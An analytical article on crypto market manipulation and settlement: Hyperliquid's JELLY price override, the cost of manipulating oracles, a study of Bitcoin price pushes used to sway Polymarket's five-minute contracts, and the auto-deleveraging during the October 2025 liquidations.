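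Hyperliquid's validators then removed JELLY from the exchange and closed every position at $0.0095, the price at which the trader had opened the short. The vault ended with a profit of about $700,000.

### Two prices for one contract

Traders who had bet on JELLY rising lost out because the market price was almost four times the settlement price. Hyperliquid later said its foundation would refund them as if their positions had closed at $0.037555, except for addresses it had flagged. The exclusion suggests Hyperliquid thought that whoever had driven up the price also stood to gain from long positions.

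The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the vault's position. Suppose it was losing $10 million at $0.037555. It gained $0.7 million at $0.0095, so a price difference of $0.028055 changed its result by $10.7 million. That implies a short of about 380 million tokens, taken over at an average price of about 1.13 cents. The choice of settlement price then had these effects on the vault and on a trader who had gone long on 1 million tokens at 2 cents:

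| Settlement price | The vault | The trader |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0095 | Gains about $0.7 million | Loses $10,500 |
| $0.037555 | Loses about $10 million | Gains $17,555 |

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the $8 million figure. A short of that size opened at $0.0095 would have covered about 842 million tokens and lost $23.6 million at the higher price. The $8 million may be the position's value after JELLY had risen, or the vault may have inherited only part of the position.

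A trader in the example who qualified for the refund would receive $28,055, enough to turn the loss into the gain. Traders who had bet against JELLY kept the benefit of the lower price. Hyperliquid could therefore say that everyone except the flagged addresses had settled at an advantageous price. A futures market cannot normally give both sides an advantageous price, since one side's gains are the other side's losses, but here the foundation paid the difference.

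If every trader on the other side of the vault's position had qualified, the refunds for that position would have totaled about $10.7 million. The override had not removed the loss, and the refunds moved much of it from the vault's depositors to the foundation, excluding the amount the flagged addresses would have received.

Neither price was clearly correct. The $0.037555 price came from a market that somebody had deliberately squeezed, and the $0.0095 price no longer matched any market where JELLY was trading. When Kalshi settled its Khamenei contract at the last price before his death, it was at least applying an exception it had filed beforehand, whereas Hyperliquid's validators picked their price after they could see who would gain from it.

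### Whom the override protected

The argument for stepping in is that it protected the people whose deposits were in the vault. In Blockworks' *HyperLiquid faced a ‘tough situation’*, Blockworks Research analyst Boccaccio says the exchange had to choose between letting them lose money, which would erode confidence in it, and overriding the oracle to close somebody's position. He thought users would want some control over an environment where "nefarious actors" could otherwise take their funds. The losses could also have kept growing, because a token's price has no upper limit. He called the futures listings by Binance and OKX "shady" and said they made the episode look like an attack on Hyperliquid, though the two exchanges' motives are unknown.

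This is a good case for halting the market but a weaker one for the settlement price. Removing JELLY at the market price would have stopped further losses but left the vault about $10 million down. Settling at roughly $0.0113, the price at which the vault seems to have taken over the position, would have left it about even. Settling at $0.0095 instead gave the vault a profit, which was not needed to protect depositors.

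Critics focused on who made the decision. According to Blockworks, five validators run by the Hyper Foundation held more than half of the stake. The foundation supports the exchange, and the exchange's vault held one side of the contract. In the UMA disputes, some voters had bets on the questions they judged, but other voters could outweigh them. In the JELLY vote, the other validators could not outweigh the foundation's, or form a majority of the stake without them. Some validators confirmed that the vote reached a quorum, so Hyperliquid did follow a procedure, but a quorum does not make the voters independent.

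The investment firm Galois Capital called the result a "validator put". A put option limits its owner's losses by letting them sell at a guaranteed price. If validators will intervene whenever the vault loses too much, its depositors have similar protection without paying for it. They keep the vault's profits in ordinary markets but pass part of its losses in extreme ones to the traders on the other side. Professional trading firms have to allow for the chance that a winning position against the vault will not pay in full.

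Some critics compared Hyperliquid to FTX, the exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its sister company, Alameda, had used customers' money. The conflict of interest is similar, because an entity close to the exchange was also trading on it. The comparison goes too far if it implies hidden positions, because, as Boccaccio points out, all positions on Hyperliquid are visible on the blockchain, so outsiders could follow the vault's losses as they happened. Some of the criticism came from competitors. Gracy Chen, the managing director of Bitget, called the response "immature, unethical and unprofessional", but Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, had earlier accused Bitget of trading against its own customers.

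The validators faced little direct cost. The price of HYPE fell 5.8% in the 24 hours before Lim reported the refunds, though other news may have caused part of that. The refunds helped the traders more than any penalty on the validators would have, but the foundation paid them at its own discretion and could decline to do so next time.

Hyperliquid announced several changes afterwards. Validators would vote on-chain to remove assets that fell below certain thresholds. The part of the vault that takes over liquidated positions would be capped at a small percentage of the whole vault. If that part fell below a threshold, the exchange would close profitable positions on the other side, a step called auto-deleveraging, instead of automatically drawing collateral from its other vaults.

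On-chain votes leave a public record of who supported a delisting, and thresholds set in advance would make it harder to remove a token simply because the vault is losing on it. But the same validators would still be voting, and the announced terms do not include a rule for how they would choose a settlement price. Adopting one before anyone knows which side it will help would address the main complaint about JELLY more directly.

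### What market depth does to the cost

Neither platform would have faced such a choice if the token's price had been expensive enough to move. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, work out that expense for automated market makers, pools of tokens that quote prices by formula. In the common type that they study, a pool holds x tokens and y dollars, and every trade must leave the product of the two unchanged:

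xy = k.

If a pool holds x tokens and y dollars, the price of a token is y/x dollars. Buying tokens adds dollars to the pool and removes tokens, so the price rises. It takes a large trade to move the price in a large pool, and traders call the pool's size its depth.

Müller and colleagues define the cost of manipulation as the smallest loss that somebody must accept to move the oracle's price by a factor of r, when everything bought or sold is valued at the true price. For a single pool that starts at the true price, the loss is

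y(√r + 1/√r − 2).

Doubling the price costs about $121,000 when the dollar side of the pool holds $1 million, and about $1.21 million when it holds $10 million. The cost is proportional to depth. These figures include only the loss, so the trade itself would need more money up front.

The formula leaves out trading fees and assumes that the true price is known and stays fixed while the pool's price moves. That assumption fits a token with a large market elsewhere better than one like JELLY, whose price elsewhere may be just as easy to move. The formula doesn't apply to exchanges that match individual buyers and sellers, but their prices also take less money to move when there are few offers near the current price.

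Depth also matters more than the formula for combining prices from several pools, provided that traders can move freely between them. If one pool's price rises above the others, traders buy in the cheaper pools and sell in the expensive one until the prices match, so anyone trying to keep the oracle's price high has to raise the price in every pool. In the model with perfect trading between pools, the cost of doing this depends only on their combined depth, and an average and a median give the same protection. Real trading fees allow small price gaps to persist, which weakens this effect.

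### Averages, medians and trimmed means

When pools do not correct one another's prices, the choice of formula matters. With five independent pools of $2 million each, moving the plain average of their prices by 10% would cost about $22,700. Moving the median by the same amount would cost about $13,600, because only three of the five prices have to change. The average is therefore harder to manipulate here, but both sums are small, so neither formula would do much to protect a platform that stood to lose millions from a 10% error.

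Very large distortions can reverse the ranking. In a single pool, each further rise in the price costs more until the price has tripled, and less after that. One extreme price can then move an average a long way, but a median is not affected by how extreme that price is. To move a weighted median, an attacker has to distort the prices in pools with at least half of the weight. Müller and colleagues prove that weighting pools by their depth gives a median the greatest possible protection against distortions of any size. For an average, they prove this only for small distortions, and no single set of weights is best for every size.

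Hernando-Veciana, an economist at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, asks why traditional financial benchmarks generally use averages while oracles for blockchain finance generally use medians. The benchmarks include the Euribor interest rate and the daily 4 p.m. exchange rates in London, and the oracles include MakerDAO's and Tellor's. He explains the difference by separating the variable cost of manipulation, which rises with the size of each distortion, from the fixed cost, which applies to every distorted price, however slight the distortion.

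If only variable costs matter, and each extra bit of distortion costs more than the last, the cheapest manipulation is a small, equal shift in every price, which an average resists best. If only fixed costs matter, a large distortion costs no more than a small one, so the danger is a few wildly wrong prices. A median is then the best defense because it forces a manipulator to pay the fixed cost on many prices.

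Hernando-Veciana argues that blockchain markets are often closer to the second case. Flash loans, which are borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, can make the variable cost negligible. The fixed costs can be high, because distorting each price takes at least one transaction, and a manipulator may have to make large payments to the people who assemble blocks to get transactions into a particular order. The balance depends on which prices the oracle reads, and variable costs are more likely to matter when it uses the price at the end of each block.

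When both costs matter, the best choice in his model is a trimmed mean, which discards an equal share of the highest and lowest prices and averages the rest. For example, dropping the highest and lowest of 100, 100, 101, 101 and 150 leaves an average of about 100.7, close to the median of 101. The higher the fixed costs are relative to the variable ones, the more the oracle should trim, until only the median remains. The oracle should trim less when pools are deeper, because large distortions in them cost more.

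The two studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. Müller and colleagues find that averages work better against small distortions in a model with no fixed costs, where each further increase in the distortion costs more than the last. Hernando-Veciana also recommends an average under those conditions. Both favour giving more weight to prices that are harder to move, although Hernando-Veciana bases the weights on the fixed cost of distorting each price when fixed costs dominate.

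For a token that trades in three small markets, two distorted prices are enough to distort the median across venues. Hyperliquid also takes a median across validators, which guards against a faulty or dishonest validator but not against a distorted market, because honest validators looking at the same exchanges will all report the same distorted price. Averaging prices over time can make a brief jump less useful to a manipulator, but it also delays the response to a genuine price change.

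### Limits on what a false price can earn

The defence against price manipulation depends on how much an attacker could gain as well as on the cost of moving the price. Müller and colleagues consider a platform safe when that cost is much greater than B, the most that somebody could gain by keeping the price off by a factor of r for a given time. This is the same comparison as the one between stake and gain in a token vote, with market depth in place of stake.

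Limits on open interest reduce B. In the pool with $1 million, doubling the price costs about $121,000. A position worth $100,000 before the move would gain $100,000, less than the manipulation cost, while a $5 million position would gain $5 million. Even if a platform cannot deepen a small token's market, it can refuse to let $5 million positions depend on that market. The limit has to cover all accounts together, since one person can open several, and it also has to keep manipulation unprofitable for price changes other than a doubling.

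The gain at Mango came from loans whose size depended on the value of the borrower's MNGO positions. A cap on loans against MNGO would therefore have limited the loss even with the oracle reporting the inflated price. It would also have limited how much honest holders could borrow against their tokens, which is a real drawback for a platform whose own token is meant to be useful.

Hyperliquid chose to tie its limits on open interest to each token's market capitalisation. This would keep the largest positions out of the smallest tokens, and the limits can change as a token grows or shrinks. But market capitalisation counts every token at the current price, including those that nobody is offering to trade. Two tokens with market capitalisations of $20 million would get the same limit even if one had $5 million in its pools and the other $200,000. By the formula for a single pool, doubling the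 second token's price would cost one twenty-fifth as much. A limit based on measured depth would follow the risk more closely, but the platform would have to keep measuring, because depth can vanish within minutes when traders withdraw their money.

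## Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract

The prices of MNGO and JELLY were easy to move because few people traded the tokens. Bitcoin has the deepest market in crypto, yet traders may have moved its price for two months in early 2026 to win bets on Polymarket. The evidence comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, in which David Dai and Ruizhe Jia of Stanford and Shihao Yu of Singapore Management University treat the launch of one contract as a natural experiment.

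The contract is a bet on whether Bitcoin will finish a five-minute period at or above its starting price. An Up token pays $1 if it does, and a Down token pays $1 if it doesn't. A new contract opens every five minutes, so 288 settle each day. In a typical contract, about 1,700 wallets trade 105,000 tokens, while traders on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, buy and sell about $3.15 million of Bitcoin.

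In half of the five-minute periods, Bitcoin's price changed by less than 0.066%, or $66 at a price of $100,000. A perpetual future gains or loses very little on such a move, but an Up token pays the full dollar whether Bitcoin finishes $1 or $1,000 above the target. A trader therefore doesn't have to distort the price by much, or for long, to change who gets paid.

### How Chainlink forms its price

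Polymarket settles the contract on a price from Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges. Several data firms each average the prices on the exchanges they cover, giving larger trades more weight. Each independent node operator then takes the median of the firms' averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' figures. Until August 2026, Polymarket compared one published price at the start of the contract with one at the end.

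The two medians protect against a faulty data firm or a dishonest operator. Chainlink's *Prediction Markets*, a page aimed at companies that run such markets, promises to "eliminate single points of failure or manipulation", and CryptoSlate called the data "tamper-resistant" when Polymarket adopted it. Both descriptions are fair for the data's path from the exchanges to the blockchain, but Chainlink's medians, like the one Hyperliquid takes across its validators, do not correct for distorted trading on the exchanges. Heavy buying on Binance soon raises prices on the other exchanges, so every data firm sees the increase and the contract settles on the higher price, which the oracle has reported correctly.

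Dai, Jia and Yu compared Binance's and Chainlink's prices in 5,553 contracts. Binance's price was usually about 0.025% above Chainlink's, and the gap changed little during a contract. Binance's price finished on the winning side of the target in 85% of contracts, and in every contract where Bitcoin moved by more than about 0.13%. It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the official price, but the mismatches occur when Bitcoin finishes close to the target, which is when manipulation would matter most.

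### Who pays in the model

The study models two markets. In the Bitcoin market, some traders know whether Bitcoin is worth more or less than its current price, while others buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker, who quotes prices to everyone, cannot tell the two groups apart. In the contract market, a buyer may be an ordinary bettor or a manipulator who knows nothing about Bitcoin's value but can trade Bitcoin just before the contract settles.

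If the manipulator holds Up and Bitcoin has already risen, the contract will probably pay anyway, so buying Bitcoin would waste money. If Bitcoin has fallen, a late purchase may bring the price back to the target. The manipulator improves the chance of collecting the dollar by overpaying for Bitcoin, given the evidence so far. The Bitcoin market maker knows that a late buyer may be a manipulator and so raises the price less in response. The more common these purchases become, the less each one moves the price, which limits how often the manipulator takes part.

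The market maker's caution also hurts ordinary bettors. In the study's numerical example, an Up token costs 50 cents and, by the model's formulas, a manipulator makes about one in 25 contract purchases. If an ordinary purchase of Bitcoin follows an early sale, the price would normally return exactly to the target, and Up would win half the time. Because the purchase might come from a manipulator, the market maker leaves the price slightly below the target, and Up wins only 37% of the time. Other sequences of trades are unaffected, so the token's overall chance of paying out falls from 50% to 47%. The bettor loses about 3 cents on average, even if no manipulator trades in that contract.

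Most of what bettors lose goes to the contract's market maker. Whether customers choose Up or Down, the contract they buy is worth less than 50 cents on average, because either purchase makes Bitcoin traders suspicious of a late move in that direction. The maker charges 50 cents and keeps the difference. Competition doesn't force it to charge less, because its selling price would then be below its buying price. Averaged over all contract purchases in the example, bettors lose 2.8 cents. Of that, the maker keeps about 2.0 cents, 0.6 cents covers the cost of moving Bitcoin's price, and 0.2 cents is the manipulator's profit.

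Bitcoin's price becomes less informative because a late purchase is weaker evidence of what informed traders know. This also makes the Bitcoin market more liquid. Its market maker loses money to better-informed customers, so it can offer better prices when more of the late orders carry no information, which benefits anyone who only wants to buy Bitcoin. Part of the lost information comes from a simplification in the model, which gives the last trade before settlement to the manipulator instead of an informed trader.

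Earlier research on prediction markets was more reassuring about manipulation. As Dai, Jia and Yu recount, Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can improve a market's accuracy, because misleading orders make it more profitable to trade on good information. In laboratory markets that Hanson and Oprea ran with David Porter, other traders anticipated and discounted the manipulators' orders. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf found that attempts to manipulate real political markets had only brief effects.

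Those manipulators traded the contract itself, which could distort the forecast but not the election. Moving Bitcoin's price at settlement changes the outcome, so a trader who correctly judges where Bitcoin would otherwise have finished can still lose. A 1992 model by Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi is a closer precedent. In it, a trader takes a position in cash-settled futures and then moves the price that determines the position's value. Uninformed traders lose and the underlying market becomes more liquid in this model too, but the underlying price remains just as informative.

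### The last ten seconds

The experiment compares Binance trading across three periods:

| Period | Polymarket contracts of this kind | Length |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 to October 8, 2025 | None | 100 days |
| October 9, 2025 to February 11, 2026 | Fifteen-minute and, from October 15, four-hour | 126 days |
| February 12 to April 8, 2026 | Five-minute as well | 56 days |

Dai, Jia and Yu divided Binance trading into five-minute windows, and each window into ten-second slices. In each slice they measured net order flow, the difference between the dollar value of Bitcoin that traders actively bought and sold. Because some months are busier than others, they compared the last slice of each window with its first 25, then compared that gap with the same gap in 2025, before any of the contracts existed.

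After the February launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds was about 50% higher on this measure. Price moves were 15% larger, and there were 5% more offers close to the current price, as the model predicts. About a tenth of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas no reversal was detectable before the launch.

Comparisons among contracts from the same weeks are more persuasive, because something else might have changed on Binance in February. In about 6% of contracts, Up was trading between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left. The jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in these near-even contracts as in the rest, and about a quarter of the final price move reversed. Offers near the current price also increased on Binance, while market makers on Polymarket withdrew most of theirs. News about Bitcoin should not arrive more often in the last seconds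 of near-even contracts, and a price change caused by news should last longer than ten seconds.

The reversals also suggest that the damage to Bitcoin's price was small. The distortion was a fraction of an already small move and mostly reversed within seconds, so it matters very little to someone holding Bitcoin, although it matters a great deal to someone holding an Up token.

### Favourites that lost

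To find the contracts most likely to have been manipulated, the researchers divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds by its typical size earlier in the same contract. They labelled the top tenth as manipulated, which gave 1,613 contracts out of 16,073. In each of these, the final ten-second flow was at least 16 times the typical size. The researchers chose the one-tenth share themselves, so the study does not estimate how many contracts were actually manipulated.

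The next table shows how often the less favoured side won:

| Price of the favoured side with ten seconds left | Upsets in other contracts | Upsets when a labelled burst went against the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

The last row is the most striking, but it covers only 304 contracts, and the near-certain favourite lost in about 104 of them. In another 300 labelled contracts with near-certain favourites, the burst supported the side that was already winning. A manipulator had little reason to pay for those bursts, so the label probably also includes ordinary trading. It is also more likely to pick out bursts in quiet periods, because one large order stands out more when there is little other trading.

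Dai, Jia and Yu say the comparison is not mechanical, because they chose the contracts by the size of the burst, not by its direction or the result. But heavy buying raises Bitcoin's price whatever the buyer's motive, and a large enough rise will produce an upset. They acknowledge this when discussing data from later in the year, noting that "large flows accompany news". The upsets show that late trading could decide the contracts, but the case that somebody traded in order to decide them depends more on the timing, the reversals and the concentration in near-even contracts.

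### The 821 wallets

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate each wallet's profit. They called a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five labelled contracts and made at least $2,000 on them overall. They identified market makers by their trading behaviour and put everyone else in a third group:

| Group | Wallets | Result on labelled contracts | Result on other contracts |
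|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators, as defined | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

These totals do not show that the 821 wallets manipulated anything. Among 243,000 wallets, some will make $2,000 by luck or skill, and the definition puts all of them in the first group. Because one trader's gain on Polymarket is another's loss, the remaining wallets must then show a loss. The winners also failed to profit on other contracts. Luck would produce roughly that result, since people who were lucky in one set of contracts would not be expected to do well in another, but the researchers take it as a sign that the winners' advantage came from manipulation.

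Changing the cut-offs moved the winners' total between $4.1 million and $10 million, so the result does not depend on the exact cut-offs of five contracts and $2,000. But every version still selects wallets by profit. The totals also leave out Polymarket's fees and any money the same people lost trading Bitcoin on Binance, so a manipulator's true profit would be smaller.

Market makers lost money on the labelled contracts, which does not fit the model well, because in the model the contract maker gains the most. They made $3.1 million on the other contracts. That could include the benefit the model predicts, since its maker earns a little on every sale, but it could equally be ordinary income from quoting prices.

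The largest gap in the evidence is the link between the people buying Bitcoin on Binance and the winning wallets on Polymarket. Binance's public data do not identify its customers, so nobody outside the exchange can match the two groups. Elton Shehdula, head of research at the blockchain data firm Allium, told Bloomberg that "the pattern looks real to me" but that the harder question was whether the two groups were connected.

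### Could it be hedging?

Market makers might have caused the bursts without meaning to change the result. A maker that has sold many Up tokens loses money if Bitcoin finishes above the target. Buying Bitcoin would offset some of that loss, and the purchase itself could push the price over the target.

Dai, Jia and Yu argue that the bursts came too late to be hedges. In labelled contracts with an upward burst, the makers' exposure grew steadily to about 1,350 tokens before the last ten seconds. A maker who hedged as this exposure grew would have bought Bitcoin steadily too. But Binance had almost no net buying in the first 215 seconds, and then about $1.7 million in the last ten.

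A maker might still have waited until the end. The paper argues that nobody would buy $1.7 million of Bitcoin to avoid losing about $1,400, but the size of the purchase alone does not rule out a hedge. If Bitcoin rises by 0.04%, a $1.7 million holding gains only $680, about half of what the makers stood to lose. A move of that size can decide the payout of a near-even contract, so a full hedge could well require a position in the millions. Trading costs would probably make such a hedge a poor use of money.

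The paper's best argument for manipulation comes from near-certain contracts. When Up trades at 95 cents or 5 cents, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet many of the upsets happened in these contracts. Hedging could explain some of the buying in near-even contracts, and news could explain some upsets of near-certain favourites, but manipulation explains both more simply, along with the large reversals in near-even contracts.

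### What a longer contract changes

The fifteen-minute contract used the same Chainlink price and was the most heavily traded of its kind before February 2026. It settles at every third five-minute mark, so the researchers compared those marks with the others. Automated traders may favour round times anyway, so they then compared them with the same marks before the contract launched. Net order flow in the last ten seconds rose by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. They found no detectable increase in the size of price moves and no added reversal.

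In the model, this depends on how much time Bitcoin has to move away from the target. As more informed traders buy or sell, the price usually ends up too far from the target for one late order to change the result. With the numbers from the earlier example, a late push could change the result in 50% of contracts after one round of ordinary trading, 26% after five and 10% after fifteen.

But this explains only why fewer fifteen-minute contracts are close at the end. One that is near even with ten seconds left should be as tempting as a five-minute contract in the same position. Before February, the last-ten-second jump was only 27% larger in near-even fifteen-minute contracts than in the others, with no additional reversal. That result comes from 229 near-even contracts, and the model does not explain why the difference is so small.

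The researchers found 132 occasions after the five-minute contract's launch when a fifteen-minute contract was near even at its close but the five-minute contract ending at the same moment was not. On those occasions, order flow jumped about three times as much as when neither contract was near even, and more of the price move reversed. Their summary that manipulation was "largely absent" from fifteen-minute contracts therefore fits the months before February better than the months after.

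A longer contract still reduces the number of opportunities. About 6% of the 288 daily five-minute contracts were near even at the end, or roughly 17 a day. Before February, about 4% of the 96 daily fifteen-minute contracts were near even at the end, or roughly four a day. Switching to the longer contract would help most traders, but it would not protect those holding one of the four near-even contracts.

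### A sixty-second average

The first version of the study appeared on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it on July 15. Unchained wrote at the time that the researchers mainly recommended a longer settlement window. On July 30, Polymarket announced that it would settle on a time-weighted average price, which averages the price over a period instead of taking a single reading. According to Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026), the rule took effect on August 7 with a 30-second average for five-minute contracts, and the averaging period increased to 60 seconds on August 14. The opening price that Bitcoin has to match is now an average too. The changelog does not give a reason for the switch.

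Suppose the target is $100,000 and Bitcoin trades at $99,980 for the first 50 seconds of the final minute. Somebody then buys enough to hold it at $100,040 for the last ten seconds. Under the old rule, the closing price is $100,040 and Up wins. Under the new one, the settlement price is

(50 × $99,980 + 10 × $100,040) ÷ 60 = $99,990,

and Down wins. The purchase raised Bitcoin by $60, but it raised the average by only $10, because the higher price lasted for one sixth of the minute.

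Dai, Jia and Yu compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule:

| | May 20 to August 6, single price | August 14 to October 31, 60-second average |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in last-ten-second order flow since 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Size of the jump in near-even contracts, compared with others | 3.3 times | No detectable difference |
| Near-certain favourites that lost when a large burst opposed them | 27% | 2.5% |
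| Near-certain favourites that lost in other contracts | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of the same 921 wallets on labelled contracts | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

For the favourites, the researchers measured certainty 10 seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before the end, when the averaging begins, under the new one.

The overall jump in order flow had already fallen from 50% in the spring to 30% before the switch, so the new rule does not explain the whole decline. The pattern in near-even contracts is better evidence of its effect, because it was almost as strong in the summer as in the spring and then disappeared.

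Average trading per contract also fell, from about $35,600 to $22,600. On August 17, Polymarket shortened the delay on orders that accept an existing offer in its crypto markets from 250 to 50 milliseconds, then raised it to 150 on September 4. These changes could affect who makes money on Polymarket, but they are unlikely to explain why Binance order flow stopped jumping in near-even contracts. The fifteen-minute contracts moved to an average on the same day as the five-minute contracts, so they cannot serve as a comparison group.

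The switch to an average also doesn't show whether hedging caused the bursts of late trading. An average reduces how much a market maker can lose in the last ten seconds, so bursts caused by hedging should have shrunk too. The rule helps bettors whatever the cause, because late trading has less influence on whether they get paid.

### From $7.4 million to $8,000

The fall in the wallets' profits is one of the weakest results, though it is the most quotable. The researchers chose the 921 wallets because they had made money between May and August, using the same selection rule that had produced the 821 in the spring. Any group chosen this way should do worse afterwards, since some of its members were merely lucky. Only 323 of the wallets still traded under the new settlement rule, and the rest could not earn anything. A fairer test would follow the 821 wallets from the spring into the summer,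 when Polymarket still used a single price. If they had kept earning large profits on labelled contracts then, luck would be a poor explanation.

Another of the study's checks gives a rough idea of how much profit selection alone could produce. For the period after the switch, the researchers labelled the top tenth of contracts by net order flow over the whole final minute and applied the same profit rule, which picked out 184 wallets with $1.1 million in gains. Adjusting for the lower trading per contract in that period raises the figure to about $1.8 million. If those gains came only from luck and ordinary skill, the same causes might account for about a quarter of the earlier $7.4 million. This estimate assumes that profits grow in line with trading volume, but it suggests that selection explains part of the original profits and probably not most of them.

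The final-minute data also help show whether manipulators had started earlier. Before the last ten seconds, net order flow rose by 3% to 9% in parts of the minute, but by no more in near-even contracts than in others. The winners' combined gains averaged about $5,700 in the labelled contracts and $5,600 in the rest. A large operation spread over the full minute should have left a clearer trace, although a small one could have gone unnoticed.

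The average is ready as soon as the contract ends, so it does not delay payment. It mainly disadvantages people who like to bet at the last moment. The share of trading in the final ten seconds fell from 6.7% to 1%, because most of the settlement price is already fixed by then. Traditional exchanges that list similar contracts also avoid relying on a single trade. Dai, Jia and Yu note that CME Group's hourly contracts use a volume-weighted average over the final 30 seconds or minute, and that Nasdaq's options on the Nasdaq-100 settle on prices from its closing auction, which combines orders from many participants.

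## The liquidations of October 10, 2025

Unlike a bettor on Polymarket, a trader in perpetual futures can lose more than they put down. On October 10, 2025, so many traders did that several exchanges forcibly closed winning positions to stay solvent. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports that more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about 1.6 million accounts were liquidated within a few hours of an unscheduled announcement of 100% US tariffs on Chinese imports. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) found that the most heavily traded coins, including Bitcoin, fell 10% to 20% from their average price earlier that day, and that several smaller coins lost more than half their value.

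### From the mark price to a forced sale and back

An example in Chitra (2026), in *Autodeleveraging*, shows how a falling price creates a debt. A trader puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 bet on a coin rising, and the exchange's rules call for liquidation once the price has fallen 9%. In a crash the price can jump past that level, or there may be no buyers near it, so the result depends on where the exchange manages to sell:

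| Sale price, compared with the entry price | Trader's loss | What is left of the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 9% lower | $900 | $100 |
| 10% lower | $1,000 | Nothing |
| 12% lower | $1,200 | A $200 debt |

Traders on the other side have still gained $1,200, so the exchange must cover the missing $200. It first uses an insurance fund, which it builds from fees in normal times. Chitra cites mid-2025 estimates of about $300 million for the fund at OKX and $150 million at Bybit. If exchanges had closed all $19 billion of positions 2% too late, as in the last row, the shortfall would have been $380 million.

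A liquidation is also a sale, so it pushes the price down further. The mark price then falls too, and the next trader's position reaches its liquidation threshold. Because Hyperliquid's mark price draws partly on other exchanges, forced selling on one exchange can also cause liquidations on another.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) estimated the strength of this loop on Hyperliquid, where every forced trade is public. In the half hour from 20:50 UTC, each 1% fall in Bitcoin came with about $59 million of forced sales, and sales of that size moved the price by about 0.2%. A 1% fall would therefore cause a further fall of 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of about 1.24%. If $59 million of sales had moved the price by 1%, each round would have been as large as the one before, and the fall would not have stopped on its own.

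By this estimate, Hyperliquid's own loop added only about a quarter to the original shock. But forced selling on Binance and elsewhere was moving the same prices at the same time, so the loop across the whole market could have been much stronger. Garcia Seuma reaches a similarly low figure by counting the first half hour of forced sales as the shock and only later sales as feedback. This method is less convincing because liquidations can trigger one another within seconds.

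### Hyperliquid minute by minute

Garcia Seuma's figures for forced sales and Campbell and colleagues' figures for auto-deleveraging (ADL) give this sequence for Hyperliquid:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00 to 20:50 | $55 million of forced sales reach the order book |
| 20:50 to 21:20 | $644 million of forced sales reach the order book |
| 21:16:05 | A first wave of ADL closes $177 million of positions, led by the smaller tokens HYPE, PUMP and FARTCOIN |
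| 21:16:56 | A second wave closes $93 million |
| 21:17:06 | A third wave closes $387 million, mainly in ether, Solana, Bitcoin and XRP |
| 21:19 | The worst minute for forced sales, at $641 million |
| 21:20 to 22:10 | $71 million of forced sales reach the order book |
| 22:10 to midnight | About $1 million of forced sales reach the order book |

In the worst minute, other traders bought only $64 million of what Hyperliquid had to sell. Its backstop, the vault of users' deposits that had inherited the losing JELLY position in March, took $576 million. The vault took over these positions directly, so they did not push the price down as sales on the order book would have. This is one reason the measured loop was weak.

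The forced-sale figures probably cover only Bitcoin contracts, since Garcia Seuma sorts them by Bitcoin's price, so they should not be added to the ADL figures. Campbell and colleagues count $2.047 billion of ADL that day in the 75 coins they studied. Chitra includes more coins and counts about $2.1 billion in 12 minutes, across 34,983 closures and 19,337 wallets.

Nobody outside Binance can make a table like this for the exchange, because it has stopped publishing its files of individual liquidations and keeps its account-level ADL records private. Public data show that open interest in its Bitcoin contract fell by 24.6%, compared with falls of 45% to 70% in six major contracts on Hyperliquid. Chitra suggests that Binance overused ADL far more than Hyperliquid did, but there is much less evidence for that comparison than for the Hyperliquid figures.

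### Which winners lose their positions

In ADL, the exchange pairs a bankrupt trader's position with a winning one on the other side and closes both at a price that keeps the exchange solvent. On October 10 the winners were mostly traders who had bet on falling prices. They kept their profit up to the closing price but lost the position. Those who had been using it to hedge coins they owned were exposed to the crash again.

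Most exchanges choose the winners with a queue that BitMEX, another derivatives exchange, introduced by 2016. It ranks traders by percentage profit multiplied by leverage, then closes the first position completely before moving to the next. Campbell and colleagues propose cutting the most leveraged accounts first instead. Suppose an exchange has to close $400,000 of positions, and three winning traders have $100,000 each in their accounts:

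| | Trader A | Trader B | Trader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | $300,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Leverage | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Profit | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Queue score | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Position left by the queue | $0 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Position left by cutting leverage first | $300,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

The queue closes all of A's position and half of C's, although theirs are the two safer accounts. It leaves B untouched, and a price move of 12.5% against B would then create another bankruptcy. Under the leverage rule, it would take a move of 25%. The rule cuts each account by

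max(0, position − t × account value),

where t is the leverage at which the cuts add up to the required amount. Here t is 4. If the exchange had to close $600,000, t would be 2.5, and A and B would each keep $250,000.

Campbell and colleagues prove that this way of dividing the cuts minimizes the exchange's loss at every later price, when each position has its own collateral and only one coin is involved. The rule therefore needs no price forecast. It is also harder to game than the BitMEX queue, where a trader can close and reopen a position to reset its recorded profit and drop down the ranking, because doing so doesn't change the position's leverage.

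Hyperliquid's queue differs from the BitMEX one more than Campbell and colleagues' description suggests. According to Chitra, its documented score is

(mark price ÷ entry price) × (position ÷ account value).

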